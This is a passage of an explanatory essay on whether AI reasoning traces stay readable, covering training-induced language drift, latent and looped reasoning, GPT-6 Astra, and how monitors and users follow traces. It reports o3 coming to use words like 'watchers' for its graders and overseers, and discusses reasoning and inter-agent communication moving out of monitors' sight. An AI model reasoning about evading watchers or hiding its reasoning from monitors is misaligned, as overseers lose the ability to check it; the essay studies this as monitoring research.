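| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. The same weights should produce much the same text on any host if they are run properly with the same settings. A difference this large suggests that at least one company was serving R1 badly, and the scores point to the original host. It got 78 per cent of answers wrong on the questions where its traces had been least legible, against 48 per cent for the other host. Both companies apparently stored the weights at the same reduced precision, so precision would not explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offers this version of R1 itself, so there is no official copy to compare.

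A serving fault could also produce the patterns that Jose attributed to training. Small errors may accumulate as a trace gets longer, which would make the later parts worst and affect hard questions more, because their traces are longer. Most of the gibberish he found in R1 is therefore probably weak evidence about the effects of outcome-only reward.

Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He still thought the two QwQ tests had some value because he expected them to depend less on the host, though he was not confident of this. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes further trouble reproducing the effect in open models, and problems with using language models as graders. It also reports a test in which QwQ was given complete traces to answer from. The less legible traces led to more correct answers,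 but the difference disappeared after adjusting for length. Longer traces were both less legible and more likely to lead to correct answers, so a comparison that ignored length could wrongly suggest that a private language had helped the model.

### "Watchers", "marinade" and "illusions"

Hosting faults are a less likely explanation for OpenAI's models, since the company runs them itself and has studied how their wording changed during training. Words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade" recur in their traces with no obvious meaning. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an August 2026 interview with Schoen, these words become much more common as OpenAI trains a model for capability. The increase is even faster on GPQA than on alignment tests. In one comparison from Apollo's work with OpenAI, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000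 times as often as in ordinary web text.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, found similar language in GPT-5. The excerpts METR published include fragments such as "Ear illusions" between otherwise normal remarks about code. Traces from a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, contain some of the same vocabulary. This matters because METR bases its risk assessment of that model partly on those traces.

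Some of the odd words do have a meaning, which changes during training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI followed o3 through capability training, before any safety training. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" at first. Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to whoever might be grading or overseeing its work. This kind of drift is easy to miss because "the watchers may run tests" is good English. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms, whereas the apparent gibberish was obvious. They also found that the model used "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in connection with all kinds of evaluation and deception, and used it even more often than "OpenAI".

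According to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Schoen estimates that the odd words are close to their English meaning about a third of the time and otherwise too vague to interpret precisely. He thinks "craft" usually marks the point where the model switches from working on the problem to writing its answer. If so, the word has a function that readers could learn.

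The long runs of repeated words, which are the most famous examples of gibberish, may come more from OpenAI's direct training of the trace than from outcome-only reward. In a discussion accompanying *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Schoen says that o3's traces contained far fewer of these runs before safety training. Safety training included supervised fine-tuning on the traces. The changes in meaning came earlier, during capability training.

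One informal test suggests that some of these words mean little to o3. A user scattered "disclaim", "marinade" and similar words through a request, and the model did the task without mentioning them. When the user used other random words instead, the model commented on the nonsense. Schoen doesn't accept such tests as evidence about the trace, because a model may treat a user's text differently from its own reasoning.

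### A shorthand that saves nothing

*The unintelligibility is ours* describes a milder case of strange reasoning. In training, DeepSeek penalized its V3.2 model for long traces and for mixing languages. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model began in full sentences and gradually dropped verbs, spaces and most of the animals' names. This looks like an efficient shorthand that developed under pressure to be brief.

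The essay counts tokens to test whether the model's abbreviations developed to save them. "Dog" is one token, but "Dg" is two, and "Fs" takes twice as many tokens as "Fish". One abbreviated passage takes 92 tokens, while the same passage with the words written out takes 89. Since the abbreviations didn't save tokens, the model was more probably imitating the hurried notes that people write, in which "Dg" does save effort.

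The occasional Chinese supports the same conclusion. In one trace the model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound the same, so people typing Chinese phonetically can easily confuse them. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human writing.

These are a few passages, mostly from one model, and they are stronger evidence against an efficient new language than against drift in general. Schoen replies that he is predicting gradual changes in what words mean, not an alien language. He expects these changes under outcome-only reward unless the developer prevents them, and he compares the result to the private notes on his phone. Such notes can use only English words and still be unreadable to anyone else.

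The participants also disagree about why other companies' models write more clearly than o3. Clear traces could mean that a good starting point can prevent drift, or that the companies trained the traces to be clear. Anthropic's traces are among the most readable, but the company rewarded traces directly in some earlier models and then used those traces to train later ones. Companies seldom publish enough about their training to settle the question, so clear traces are weak evidence for either side.

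### What Sullivan and Koller prove

Sullivan and Koller approach the problem mathematically. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

where P is the distribution of human language, in this case the traces and answers that people would give to question x. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(P/π) over everything people might write. It is zero if the model writes exactly what people write, with the same frequencies, and it grows as the model gives less probability to things people do write. The unit is the nat. Nobody can compute P for all human language, so the proofs treat it as unknown but fixed.

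The first theorem concerns outcome-only reward. It defines a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and states that the drift at the end of such a run has no upper limit:

sup LD(π_n) = ∞

The proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the best answer, but first produces the trace that people would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, because the answers can only improve. But it shrinks the probability of every human-looking trace towards zero, and the drift grows without limit.

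The second theorem covers supervised fine-tuning. Here a run is any sequence of models that never gets worse at predicting the example texts, and there is a finite number γ such that

sup LD(π_n) ≤ γ

A model that stopped producing human writing would also predict its examples badly. The theorem assumes that the examples could include any text, however rarely, so the model must always give some probability to what people write. The value of γ depends on the examples and the starting model. If the examples are full of strange symbols, the limit may be too high to be useful.

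These two results formalize what the sum over traces already suggests, that outcome-only reward sets no limit on drift while imitation does. They don't predict how much drift will occur. The first theorem's definition allows a run to jump from plain English to the least human text possible in a single step, while real training moves in small steps from a model that has learned to write like people. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, and cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

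Their third theorem makes the claim that matters most for the readability cost. Let R(π) be the model's expected reward. For every limit ε on drift, there is a higher limit δ such that

max R(π) where LD(π) ≤ δ  >  max R(π) where LD(π) ≤ ε

Allowing more drift would always make a higher reward possible. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep improving leading models in this way. They also suggest that the theorem may explain the slight drop in performance DeepSeek found with its language-consistency reward, though they say in a footnote that mixing two human languages may not be drift in their sense.

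### Does limiting drift limit reward?

The theorem is correct, but the drift it requires need not be in the trace. It concerns the total divergence over the trace and the answer together, which splits exactly into two parts: how far the model's traces differ from people's, and how far its answers differ given the same traces.

Suppose people doing 36 + 59 always write sound working, but miscopy the result one time in ten and put down 85. A model writes exactly the same traces, word for word and with the same frequencies, but miscopies with probability e. The trace contributes nothing to the drift. The answers contribute

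LD = 0.9 · ln(0.9 / (1 − e)) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / e)

| Chance of a wrong answer, e | Expected reward | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 1.06 |

The drift is zero only when the model miscopies one sum in ten, as people do. As its error rate e approaches zero, the drift grows without limit, even though the model differs from people only in making fewer mistakes and every word of the trace is as readable as before.

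The table also shows that limiting drift might reduce accuracy only slightly. If a developer capped the drift at 0.37 nats, this model could still get 999 sums in a thousand right. The theorem proves that there is some loss, but not that it is large enough to notice. Sullivan and Koller say that they do not establish how steeply the possible reward rises with drift, and that it probably depends on the task.

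Their measure can also rank traces in the wrong order. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do in half of its attempts and produces gibberish in the other half. It gives every human text at least half the probability that people give it, so its drift is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. By this definition, it has drifted less than the perfectly readable model that makes one mistake in a million. The divergence mainly penalises a model for no longer writing what people would write, and only mildly for also writing other things.

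Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They agree that the drift in their theorem could come entirely from the answers, but insist that this is still language drift. They then consider a task that people usually fail. People's traces for it mostly contain mistakes, so if a model kept to such traces and still gave correct answers, its traces would no longer mean what they appeared to mean. To do well with traces that can be taken at face value, the model has to change them.

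The theorem is a good argument against the idea that a model could surpass people while reproducing their working exactly, but the new traces can still be in plain English. A correct proof that no mathematician has found counts as drift because a person would be very unlikely to write it, yet mathematicians may be able to follow every line. The theorem therefore doesn't show that making traces readable must reduce performance, even on tasks beyond human ability. Showing that would require evidence that some reasoning works less well in readable form, and Sullivan and Koller say they have no experiment on this theorem yet.

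### Small models on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller's experiments test the other part of the argument, whether outcome-only reward produces more drift than fine-tuning does. They used three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. They ran each kind of training five times per model, with different random seeds, for a total of thirty runs.

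They tested whether other models could follow the traces, because they could not measure drift directly. They gave three small chat models the first tenth of a trace, then the first two tenths, and so on, without the question, and had them guess the answer the trace was leading to. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. For 36 + 59, a reader who has seen "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 =" should be able to guess 95.

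| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: outcome-only reward | Accuracy: fine-tuning | Legibility to chat models | Legibility to other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The legibility columns compare the two kinds of training across all the partial traces. A negative number means that traces from outcome-only reward were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning. They were clearly harder to follow for Llama and Gemma, but there was almost no difference for Qwen. Legibility to chat models showed much the same pattern among versions with similar accuracy, so the gap is not simply due to differences in mathematical ability.

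Sullivan and Koller explain the exception by what each model had to learn. The untrained models kept writing after they had answered, inventing and answering further questions. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways of reasoning. The researchers propose that drift is a side effect of finding them, and that it occurs mainly on tasks new to the model. If they are right, drift will be worst at the limits of a model's ability, where developers most want it to improve.

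Three models are limited evidence for this, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its head start. The measure also depends on more than language, since a reader may fail to guess the answer from a clearly written trace if it leaves out a step or gives its results late. The fine-tuned models learned from the written GSM8K solutions, and chat models probably know that style well, which would make it easier to guess the answers from those traces. Sullivan and Koller give an example of drift in which a Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. They interpret this as a change in what the words refer to, but a model that gets three out of four problems wrong may just have made a mistake. They also note that none of the traces from these small models are as illegible as the excerpts from GPT-5.

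In the last column of the table, the readers are other runs of the same model instead of chat models. Each Llama trained with outcome-only reward read the traces of the four others, which differed from it only in random seed. These Llamas understood each other's traces less well than the fine-tuned Llamas understood one another's, and Gemma showed the same pattern. This suggests that separate runs drift in different directions, since if outcome-only reward led to one common shorthand, these runs should have been its best readers. Part of the gap is expected, however, because the fine-tuned runs had all imitated the same written solutions and would share a style.

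Another model may be unable to follow a trace that has drifted in this way, even if it started from the same weights and trained on the same questions. This also makes it a less dependable monitor. Qwen, whose traces hardly drifted, was the only model whose reward-trained runs read each other's traces better than its fine-tuned runs did.

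## The case for reasoning written only for machines

In September 2024, a few days after OpenAI released o1-preview, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that you can tell a developer has done reinforcement learning properly when its models stop using English in their chain of thought. If training searches for whatever leads to correct answers, a language that people developed for talking to each other is unlikely to be the best one for the model's reasoning.

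Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The trace is a tool for reaching the answer.
2. Human language is an inefficient tool for that purpose.
3. No person reads most traces.
4. A developer who gives up performance to keep traces readable therefore pays for something nobody uses.

Levy and colleagues hold a version of premise 1, since they regard the trace as working memory and warn against reading it as an explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* states premise 2, describing how a model passes rich numerical ideas through about a hundred layers, then has to squeeze the result into letters before it can continue. Premise 3 is largely a matter of fact. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' traces from users since o1, and Astral Codex Ten adds that thousands of AI systems can produce millions of pages, far more than people could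 check as they appear. The fourth step is a commercial judgement, which Mint's opinion column *Caution* describes as the idea that models could be stronger and cheaper to run if they disclosed less about how they worked. The column opposes acting on this idea, and it worries Astral Codex Ten too, so some of the clearest statements of the argument come from people who dislike its conclusion.

### How much a word can carry

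A rough calculation shows why premise 2 is attractive. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits. The internal state behind each token might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all. In theory, then, the token carries at most about one four-thousandth of what the state could hold.

This overstates the loss. Much of the state may be redundant, and the model keeps a record of its internal states for earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, which it uses when it processes later ones. But information in an ordinary model moves only upwards through the layers, so a result that appears in layer 80 is available to the layers above it in the next cycle but not to those below. If the model only computes in layer 80 that 6 + 9 produces a carry, and the lower layers need this to add the tens, the trace has to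 contain something like "carry 1".

A developer can ease this restriction by shortening the trace, by sending internal states back to lower layers without writing a token, or by passing states directly from one model to another. These methods differ greatly in how far they depart from human language.

### Shorter traces

The mildest method is to ask for fewer words. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), Xu and colleagues told ordinary chat models to work step by step but use no more than about five words per step. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 95.4 per cent with full working of about 205 tokens, and 91.1 per cent with drafts of about 44 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were almost the same.

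Training can reduce the loss. In *TokenSkip* (2025), Xia and colleagues scored each token of a trace for importance, deleted the least important ones, and fine-tuned a model on what remained. On GSM8K, the average trace of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model shrank from 313 tokens to 181, and the model's accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points.

These results support premise 2 only in part. They show that models, like people, use more words than they need. But a person in a hurry would also write a draft such as "6 + 9 = 15; carry 1; 95", and a reader can usually supply the connecting words that TokenSkip deletes. So far, terseness has saved tokens with little loss of readability. Further savings are harder to achieve than they seem because developers build token vocabularies from human text, so common words take few tokens and invented abbreviations take more, as with "Fish" and "Fs" in the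 previous section. To save tokens, a private code would therefore have to give common words new meanings.

Another way to make reasoning more efficient is to discard part of the trace. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, describes Prefix Sliding, a technique that keeps the user's prompt and the last several thousand tokens of the trace but discards many of the tokens in between. Kahn counts it among the methods that can destroy part of a trace. But the discarded text can still be in plain English, and a developer could save a copy before the model drops it.

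### Traces with the wrong meaning

If the trace is only a tool, it may not need to mean anything. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search algorithm had taken to solve it, and the correct path. They then trained other models on examples in which the steps came from a different maze. Although those steps were irrelevant to the maze being solved, these models found correct paths about as often as the models trained on the right steps. In some cases they did better, particularly on kinds of maze that had not appeared in training.

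In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to write a row of dots instead of their working. The models solved two artificial problems that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. The dots gave them extra computation without recording anything. But the models learned to use the dots only with carefully designed training examples, and the method suits problems whose parts a model can work on in parallel. When a problem takes a long series of steps and each step depends on the one before, the model still has to record its intermediate results somewhere.

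The maze experiment is good evidence that a trace can help for reasons unrelated to what it appears to mean. But it used small models, one formal task and traces that kept the layout of real ones, so it can't show that a large model could work through a difficult proof using meaningless text. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the efficiency argument. If a model does equally well with meaningful and meaningless traces, the developer may as well use the ones people can read. The case against human language needs evidence that another medium works better.

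### Feeding the state back

Latent reasoning aims to let a model reason in its internal states instead of in words. The best-known early example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). An ordinary model turns its final internal state into a token, then turns that token back into numbers for the next step. Coconut skips both conversions and uses the final state as the next input. The model does this several times, then switches back to words for the answer.

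Hao and colleagues trained the model by starting with written traces. They replaced the first step of each trace with latent states, then the first two steps, and so on. They compared the result with the same base model, the small GPT-2, trained to write its reasoning or to answer at once:

| Test | Answering at once | Written trace | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.5% | 42.9%, 25 tokens | 34.1%, 8 tokens |
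| ProntoQA (simple logic) | 93.8% | 98.8%, 93 tokens | 99.8%, 9 tokens |
| ProsQA (logic that requires search) | 76.7% | 77.5%, 49 tokens | 97.0%, 14 tokens |

On ProsQA, the model has to find a chain of statements through a network of invented categories, many of which lead nowhere. A written trace commits the model to one branch at a time. Hao and colleagues suggest that a latent state can keep several branches open at once, and the 20-point gain is the best support here for the idea that using words hinders reasoning. The mathematics result points in the opposite direction, since Coconut scored almost nine points lower while using a third as many tokens. Coconut also needed written reasoning to learn from. When the researchers left out the gradual replacement of written steps, it did no better than the model that answered at once.

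### Using the same layers twice

Looped models, also known as recurrent-depth models, send a state back to an earlier layer within a single cycle. They still write a token at the end of each cycle, and those tokens can form an ordinary trace. Raschka explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026. It has 22 blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model, often called layers. When a token's state has passed through all 22, the model sends it through the same 22 again and only then predicts the next token. Here are three of the looped models he describes:

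| Model | Distinct blocks | Passes | Blocks applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Recurrent-depth model, 3.5B (2025) | 8, of which 4 repeat | 32 | 132 |

The third model's number of passes is adjustable, and 32 is one of the settings its developers used. With 64 passes, it would apply 260 blocks to each token.

Nanbeige mainly saves memory for weights. It stores 22 blocks and runs them twice, so it does roughly the computation of a 44-block model and needs an equally large key-value cache. Sharing one cache between the two passes halved the cache but made the model worse. More passes brought small gains, which its developers decided did not justify slower and less stable training.

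Looping helps with some tasks much more than others. The 3.5-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about eight passes on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to everyday scenes, but kept improving on GSM8K and a programming test. In another experiment that Raschka summarises, looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information a model could memorise. Extra passes, roughly like a trace, let a model do more with what it knows.

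*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper, made the fairest comparison of the training computation that looped and ordinary models need. According to Raschka, it matched the two for computation per token, number of parameters and cache size, in models of up to 54 billion parameters. It estimated from fitted curves that the looped design needs about 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to predict text equally well. That saving would matter to a company that spends heavily on training, but it is much smaller than one would expect if language were holding models back by a factor of thousands. The comparison measures text prediction and gives little evidence about hard reasoning, where looping seems to help most.

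Looping does not always shorten the trace either. *Full-bandwidth transformer*, a paper from August 2026, combined each new token with the model's final internal state and fed both into the next cycle, a compromise between Coconut and ordinary text. In a base model with one billion parameters, this shortened traces on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, but the traces were no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

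### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

All these models are much smaller than the ones companies sell. The first report of recurrent depth in a leading commercial model came just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved the model's performance but would leave less of the thinking visible in Astra and similar models.

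OpenAI's confirmation was partial. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused the publication of causing undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies some looping. Pachocki's own statement doesn't mention looping. He wrote that "the depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's leading models, Astra included, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that there is no official confirmation and that a model with twice as many ordinary blocks would fit the statement equally well. OpenAI has not published the number of passes or which layers repeat. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay posted on LessWrong the day after the report, the writer guesses three or four passes.

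The depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. A token's state passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model has a depth of eight, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model. By this measure, the loop matters only because it increases how much the model can compute before it has to write something down.

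OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth either, so I use an invented figure to illustrate the scale. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Pachocki's limit would allow Astra up to 240. A 5,000-token trace would then involve up to 1.2 million layer-steps in sequence, with a token written at least once every 240 steps. Most long reasoning in Astra therefore still has to pass through text. Because Astra writes a trace, it doesn't fit Kahn's description of looped models in general as producing no natural language except the final answer. That description would fit a model that looped until it had finished reasoning.

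Claims about how much the technique saves vary widely. Kahn cites unnamed studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* claims only that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 while needing less memory. The second claim fits better with what Nanbeige's developers found, because repeating a layer takes as much computation as adding a new one. A saving of 50 per cent or more is possible if the looped model is compared with a much larger one that scores the same. None of these figures was measured on Astra, and Raschka suspects that better training methods and data account for most of its improvement.

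Astra's token use also doesn't establish how much of its reasoning has moved out of the trace. Astra writes fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same accuracy, but Raschka's explanation is that more capable models make fewer false starts. Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, wrote 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar performance. An independent test cited by Understanding AI provides stronger evidence. Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without any trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, so if that model succeeded half the time, Astra would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Astra evidently does more between tokens than other models, though the test can't separate the effect of looping from that of training. OpenAI itself reports that Astra's traces are less monitorable than those of earlier models.

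### Whether the loops will multiply

A small amount of looping now could lead to more later. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, noted that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with an adjustable number of passes that OpenAI currently keeps low. The 3.5-billion-parameter model already has such a setting. Its developers varied the number of passes during training so that users could choose 8, 32 or 64. Adding layers to an ordinary model after training is much harder.

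The same essay contains some evidence against a rapid increase. In its survey of published looped models, the number of passes falls as models grow, from 32 at 3.5 billion parameters to two at 20 billion. An AI model wrote the survey, and the essay's author mostly did not check it. Astral Codex Ten gives possible reasons for the decline. Repeating a layer adds no room for new knowledge, and computation used for another pass can't be used to write more of the trace. Most importantly, developers don't yet know how to train a model to reason at length in internal states. They first train models on a huge amount of human text, which contains a lot of human reasoning but no reasoning in vectors.

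This last reason is a serious difficulty for premise 2, which assumes that a model is equally good at using words and vectors. Nearly all its practice has been with words. Models did worse at hard mathematics when Qi and colleagues made them reason in languages they knew less well, and a model would start with no practice in a private medium. Enough training might overcome this handicap, as it might for Thai. Until someone shows this at scale, the best medium for a machine that learned from human text may well be close to human language. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which also still writes a trace for monitors to read. The blogger Zvi reviews its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

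### Passing states between models

Restricting models to words seems most wasteful when two of them work together, because one has to turn its internal states into text and the other has to build new states from that text. Two methods from 2025 let models communicate without this text.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu and colleagues had one model share its key-value cache with another. Both models process the question. A small network then converts the first model's cache into the form the second model uses and merges the two caches. A learned gate selects which layers receive the information, and the second model writes the answer. In the first version of the paper, this gave accuracy about 3 to 5 per cent higher than having the first model send the second an explanation in text, and took about half the time.

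*LatentMAS*, by Zou and colleagues, needs no training. Each agent reasons by feeding its final state back as its next input, much as Coconut does, after a mathematical adjustment that makes the state resemble a normal input. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text. Across nine tests, Zou and colleagues report that these agents were on average about 2.8 to 4.6 per cent more accurate than agents that communicate in text, used about 70 to 84 per cent fewer tokens, and answered roughly four times as fast. The accuracy gain over a single model was larger, at up to 14.6 per cent.

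Both methods save a lot of time and improve accuracy modestly, but each works only under certain conditions. LatentMAS requires agents whose internal states have the same format, which in practice means agents built from the same model. Cache-to-Cache can connect different models but needs a trained converter for each pair and direction. Connecting twelve models to one another would take 12 × 11 = 132 converters, and if new training changed one model's internal states, the 22 converters attached to it would probably need retraining. Models that communicate in text need no converters. Cache-to-Cache is therefore a sensible choice for a company that runs a fixed team of its own models, but much less suitable for an agent that has to deal with whatever model another company has deployed.

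### Another machine as the reader

Outcome-only reward trains a model to write traces that are useful to itself, but those traces may be useless to every other model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, published in March 2026, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito measured how useful traces are to other models.

They collected 84,396 traces from twelve open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test. They cut each correct trace at many points, gave the opening part to one of two small models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) or Llama-3.2-1B, and let it continue. Their main score, first-order transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy over all the cutting points. If the small model fails after seeing 20 or 40 per cent of a trace but succeeds after 60, 80 and 100 per cent,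 the trace scores 3/5 = 0.6.

A trace for 36 + 59 that began with the answer, 95, would do very well on this score, but the reader would learn nothing from it. A second score therefore measures how evenly the first successes are spread along the traces. It is low if the answer usually appears at the beginning of a model's traces or the crucial step usually comes only at the end.

These are the results on the main score for seven of the twelve models:

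| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to small models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing and most efficient models leave the traces least useful to weaker models, but the claim about performance is too strong. It describes GPT-OSS-120B well, but two of the four most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, ranked first and third for usefulness. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness. Calculated from the twelve models' overall ranks alone, the correlation is about −0.17, too weak to mean much with so few models.

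The second half, about efficiency, is better supported. Usefulness rose with trace length, with a correlation of 0.68. Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest traces and came last, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote the longest, at 5,716 tokens on average, and came second. The ranking stayed broadly similar when the researchers adjusted for length, so length is not the whole explanation. The ranking also stayed similar when they used only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. A strong model can save tokens by skipping steps it can redo internally, but a weak reader gets stuck because it can't redo them.

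Measurements of compressed traces usually leave out transfer utility, or how well a different model can use the trace. *TokenSkip* and *Chain of Draft* tested only whether the model that wrote a short trace could still use it. Transfer should be harder with looping, which lets a model do more steps without writing them, though none of these studies measured the transfer utility of a looped model. Drift also makes transfer harder, because separate training runs can drift in different directions even from the same starting point.

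The small models are an extreme case, and a reader closer to the writer in ability should need less help. But the ranking of traces was much the same with a somewhat stronger reader, OLMo-3-7B. It was also much the same on a selection of problems with other readers, including reasoning models and models from the same family as the writer. The researchers did not test people. They used only problems that all the large models had solved, so the results are weak evidence about the hardest questions.

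Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether a trace was correct. In mathematics, they planted errors in some of the traces, and Phi-3-Mini's reports of errors were far more reliable for traces from models with high transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90). For science questions, the relationship disappeared after they adjusted for length, probably because a small model that lacks the relevant facts can't check them, however clearly the trace states them.

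Current training does little to encourage traces that help other models. The researchers scored the traces with three reward models, which are programs that developers use to grade text during training. The scores had almost no relationship with transfer utility on problems that every model had solved. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that developers try rewarding a model when a weaker one succeeds with its trace. This would train models to write for machine readers, and if those readers had learned from human text, it would probably favour complete steps in ordinary language.

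### The writer's own use and another model's

The efficiency argument has some force when only the model needs to use the reasoning. A developer can cut a trace by a third or more with little loss in performance, and looping gives somewhat better performance for the same training compute. No measurement so far shows that a large model reasons better without words. Coconut did better than reasoning in words on one kind of logic puzzle but worse on school mathematics, so the approach is worth investigating further, but the outcome is uncertain.

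The argument for machine-only reasoning mostly fails when a different model has to read the reasoning. The reader needs steps that the writer could have skipped, in a code both models know, and human language is the only such code that requires no preparation. Copies of one model and fixed pairs with a trained converter are exceptions, because they can exchange internal states and gain both speed and accuracy. A developer may even want its traces to be useless to outsiders. Kahn notes that hiding part of the reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their models on it, although a company that already conceals its traces gains less from this.

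Premise 3 is true, but step 4 does not follow from it. Almost nobody reads a given trace, but other programs increasingly do. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. Automated monitors, which were trained on human text, do most of this reading.

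## Why people who use a model need to follow it

People read a model's answers and act on them, even if programs read most of its traces. Suppose a user asks how long it will take to pay off £3,000 at £150 a month. The model answers "20 months", which is correct for the question as written. But the user didn't think to mention that the debt is on a credit card that charges 2 per cent interest a month, so paying it off will take 26 months. The user will find this out in time only if the model's text shows that the answer assumes no interest.

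Cases like this are the basis of an argument that a deployed model has to be conversable:

1. The job of a deployed model is to help users do what they want.
2. Users seldom say everything they want in one message, and models sometimes misunderstand. Users therefore have to state what they want, notice misunderstandings, check results and correct the model's course.
3. They can do these things only with text they can follow.
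4. A model whose text they can't follow therefore fails at its job, however well it scores on tests.

If a chatbot tells someone that paying off their credit card debt will take "20 months, assuming no interest", almost anyone can notice the mistake. Many people with such a debt would read past "20 mo., zero-rate basis", although it contains the same information. A test that checks only for the number 20 gives both replies full marks.

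*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, by Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) of the consultancy Stripe Partners, explains what is at stake in premise 3. It studies conversations about health and money, where users may act on what a model tells them and a response that is hard to process can undermine the decision it was meant to support. *Why I'm falling out of love with Claude*, an essay by a writer who had worked on a book with Claude Opus 4.5 and found Opus 4.7 full of clichés, comes closer to the argument's conclusion. The writer argues that how a model behaves towards its users matters as well as its skill at mathematics or code, but concedes that this may not be important for purely practical uses.

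Developers mostly imply premise 1 by what they do. According to menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”*, Anthropic says it worked to make Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, write more clearly and follow style instructions more closely. A company that cared only about test scores would have had no reason to do this. But Anthropic may have done it because customers enjoy clear prose, much as DeepSeek made R1's traces readable mainly for its product. The argument requires the stronger claim that users can't do their part without clear prose.

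Step 4 is too strong for some uses. A programmer can run a model's code and see whether it works, even if the model's description of it is baffling. The step holds best where the user can check the result only by reading what the model wrote.

### Answer or trace

Most of what users need is in the answer. They can supply a missing fact if the answer includes the question "Does the debt carry interest?", and they can notice a misunderstanding if it states the model's assumption about interest. Whether the model then correctly replies "26 months" when the user writes "it charges 2 per cent a month" is a matter of conversability.

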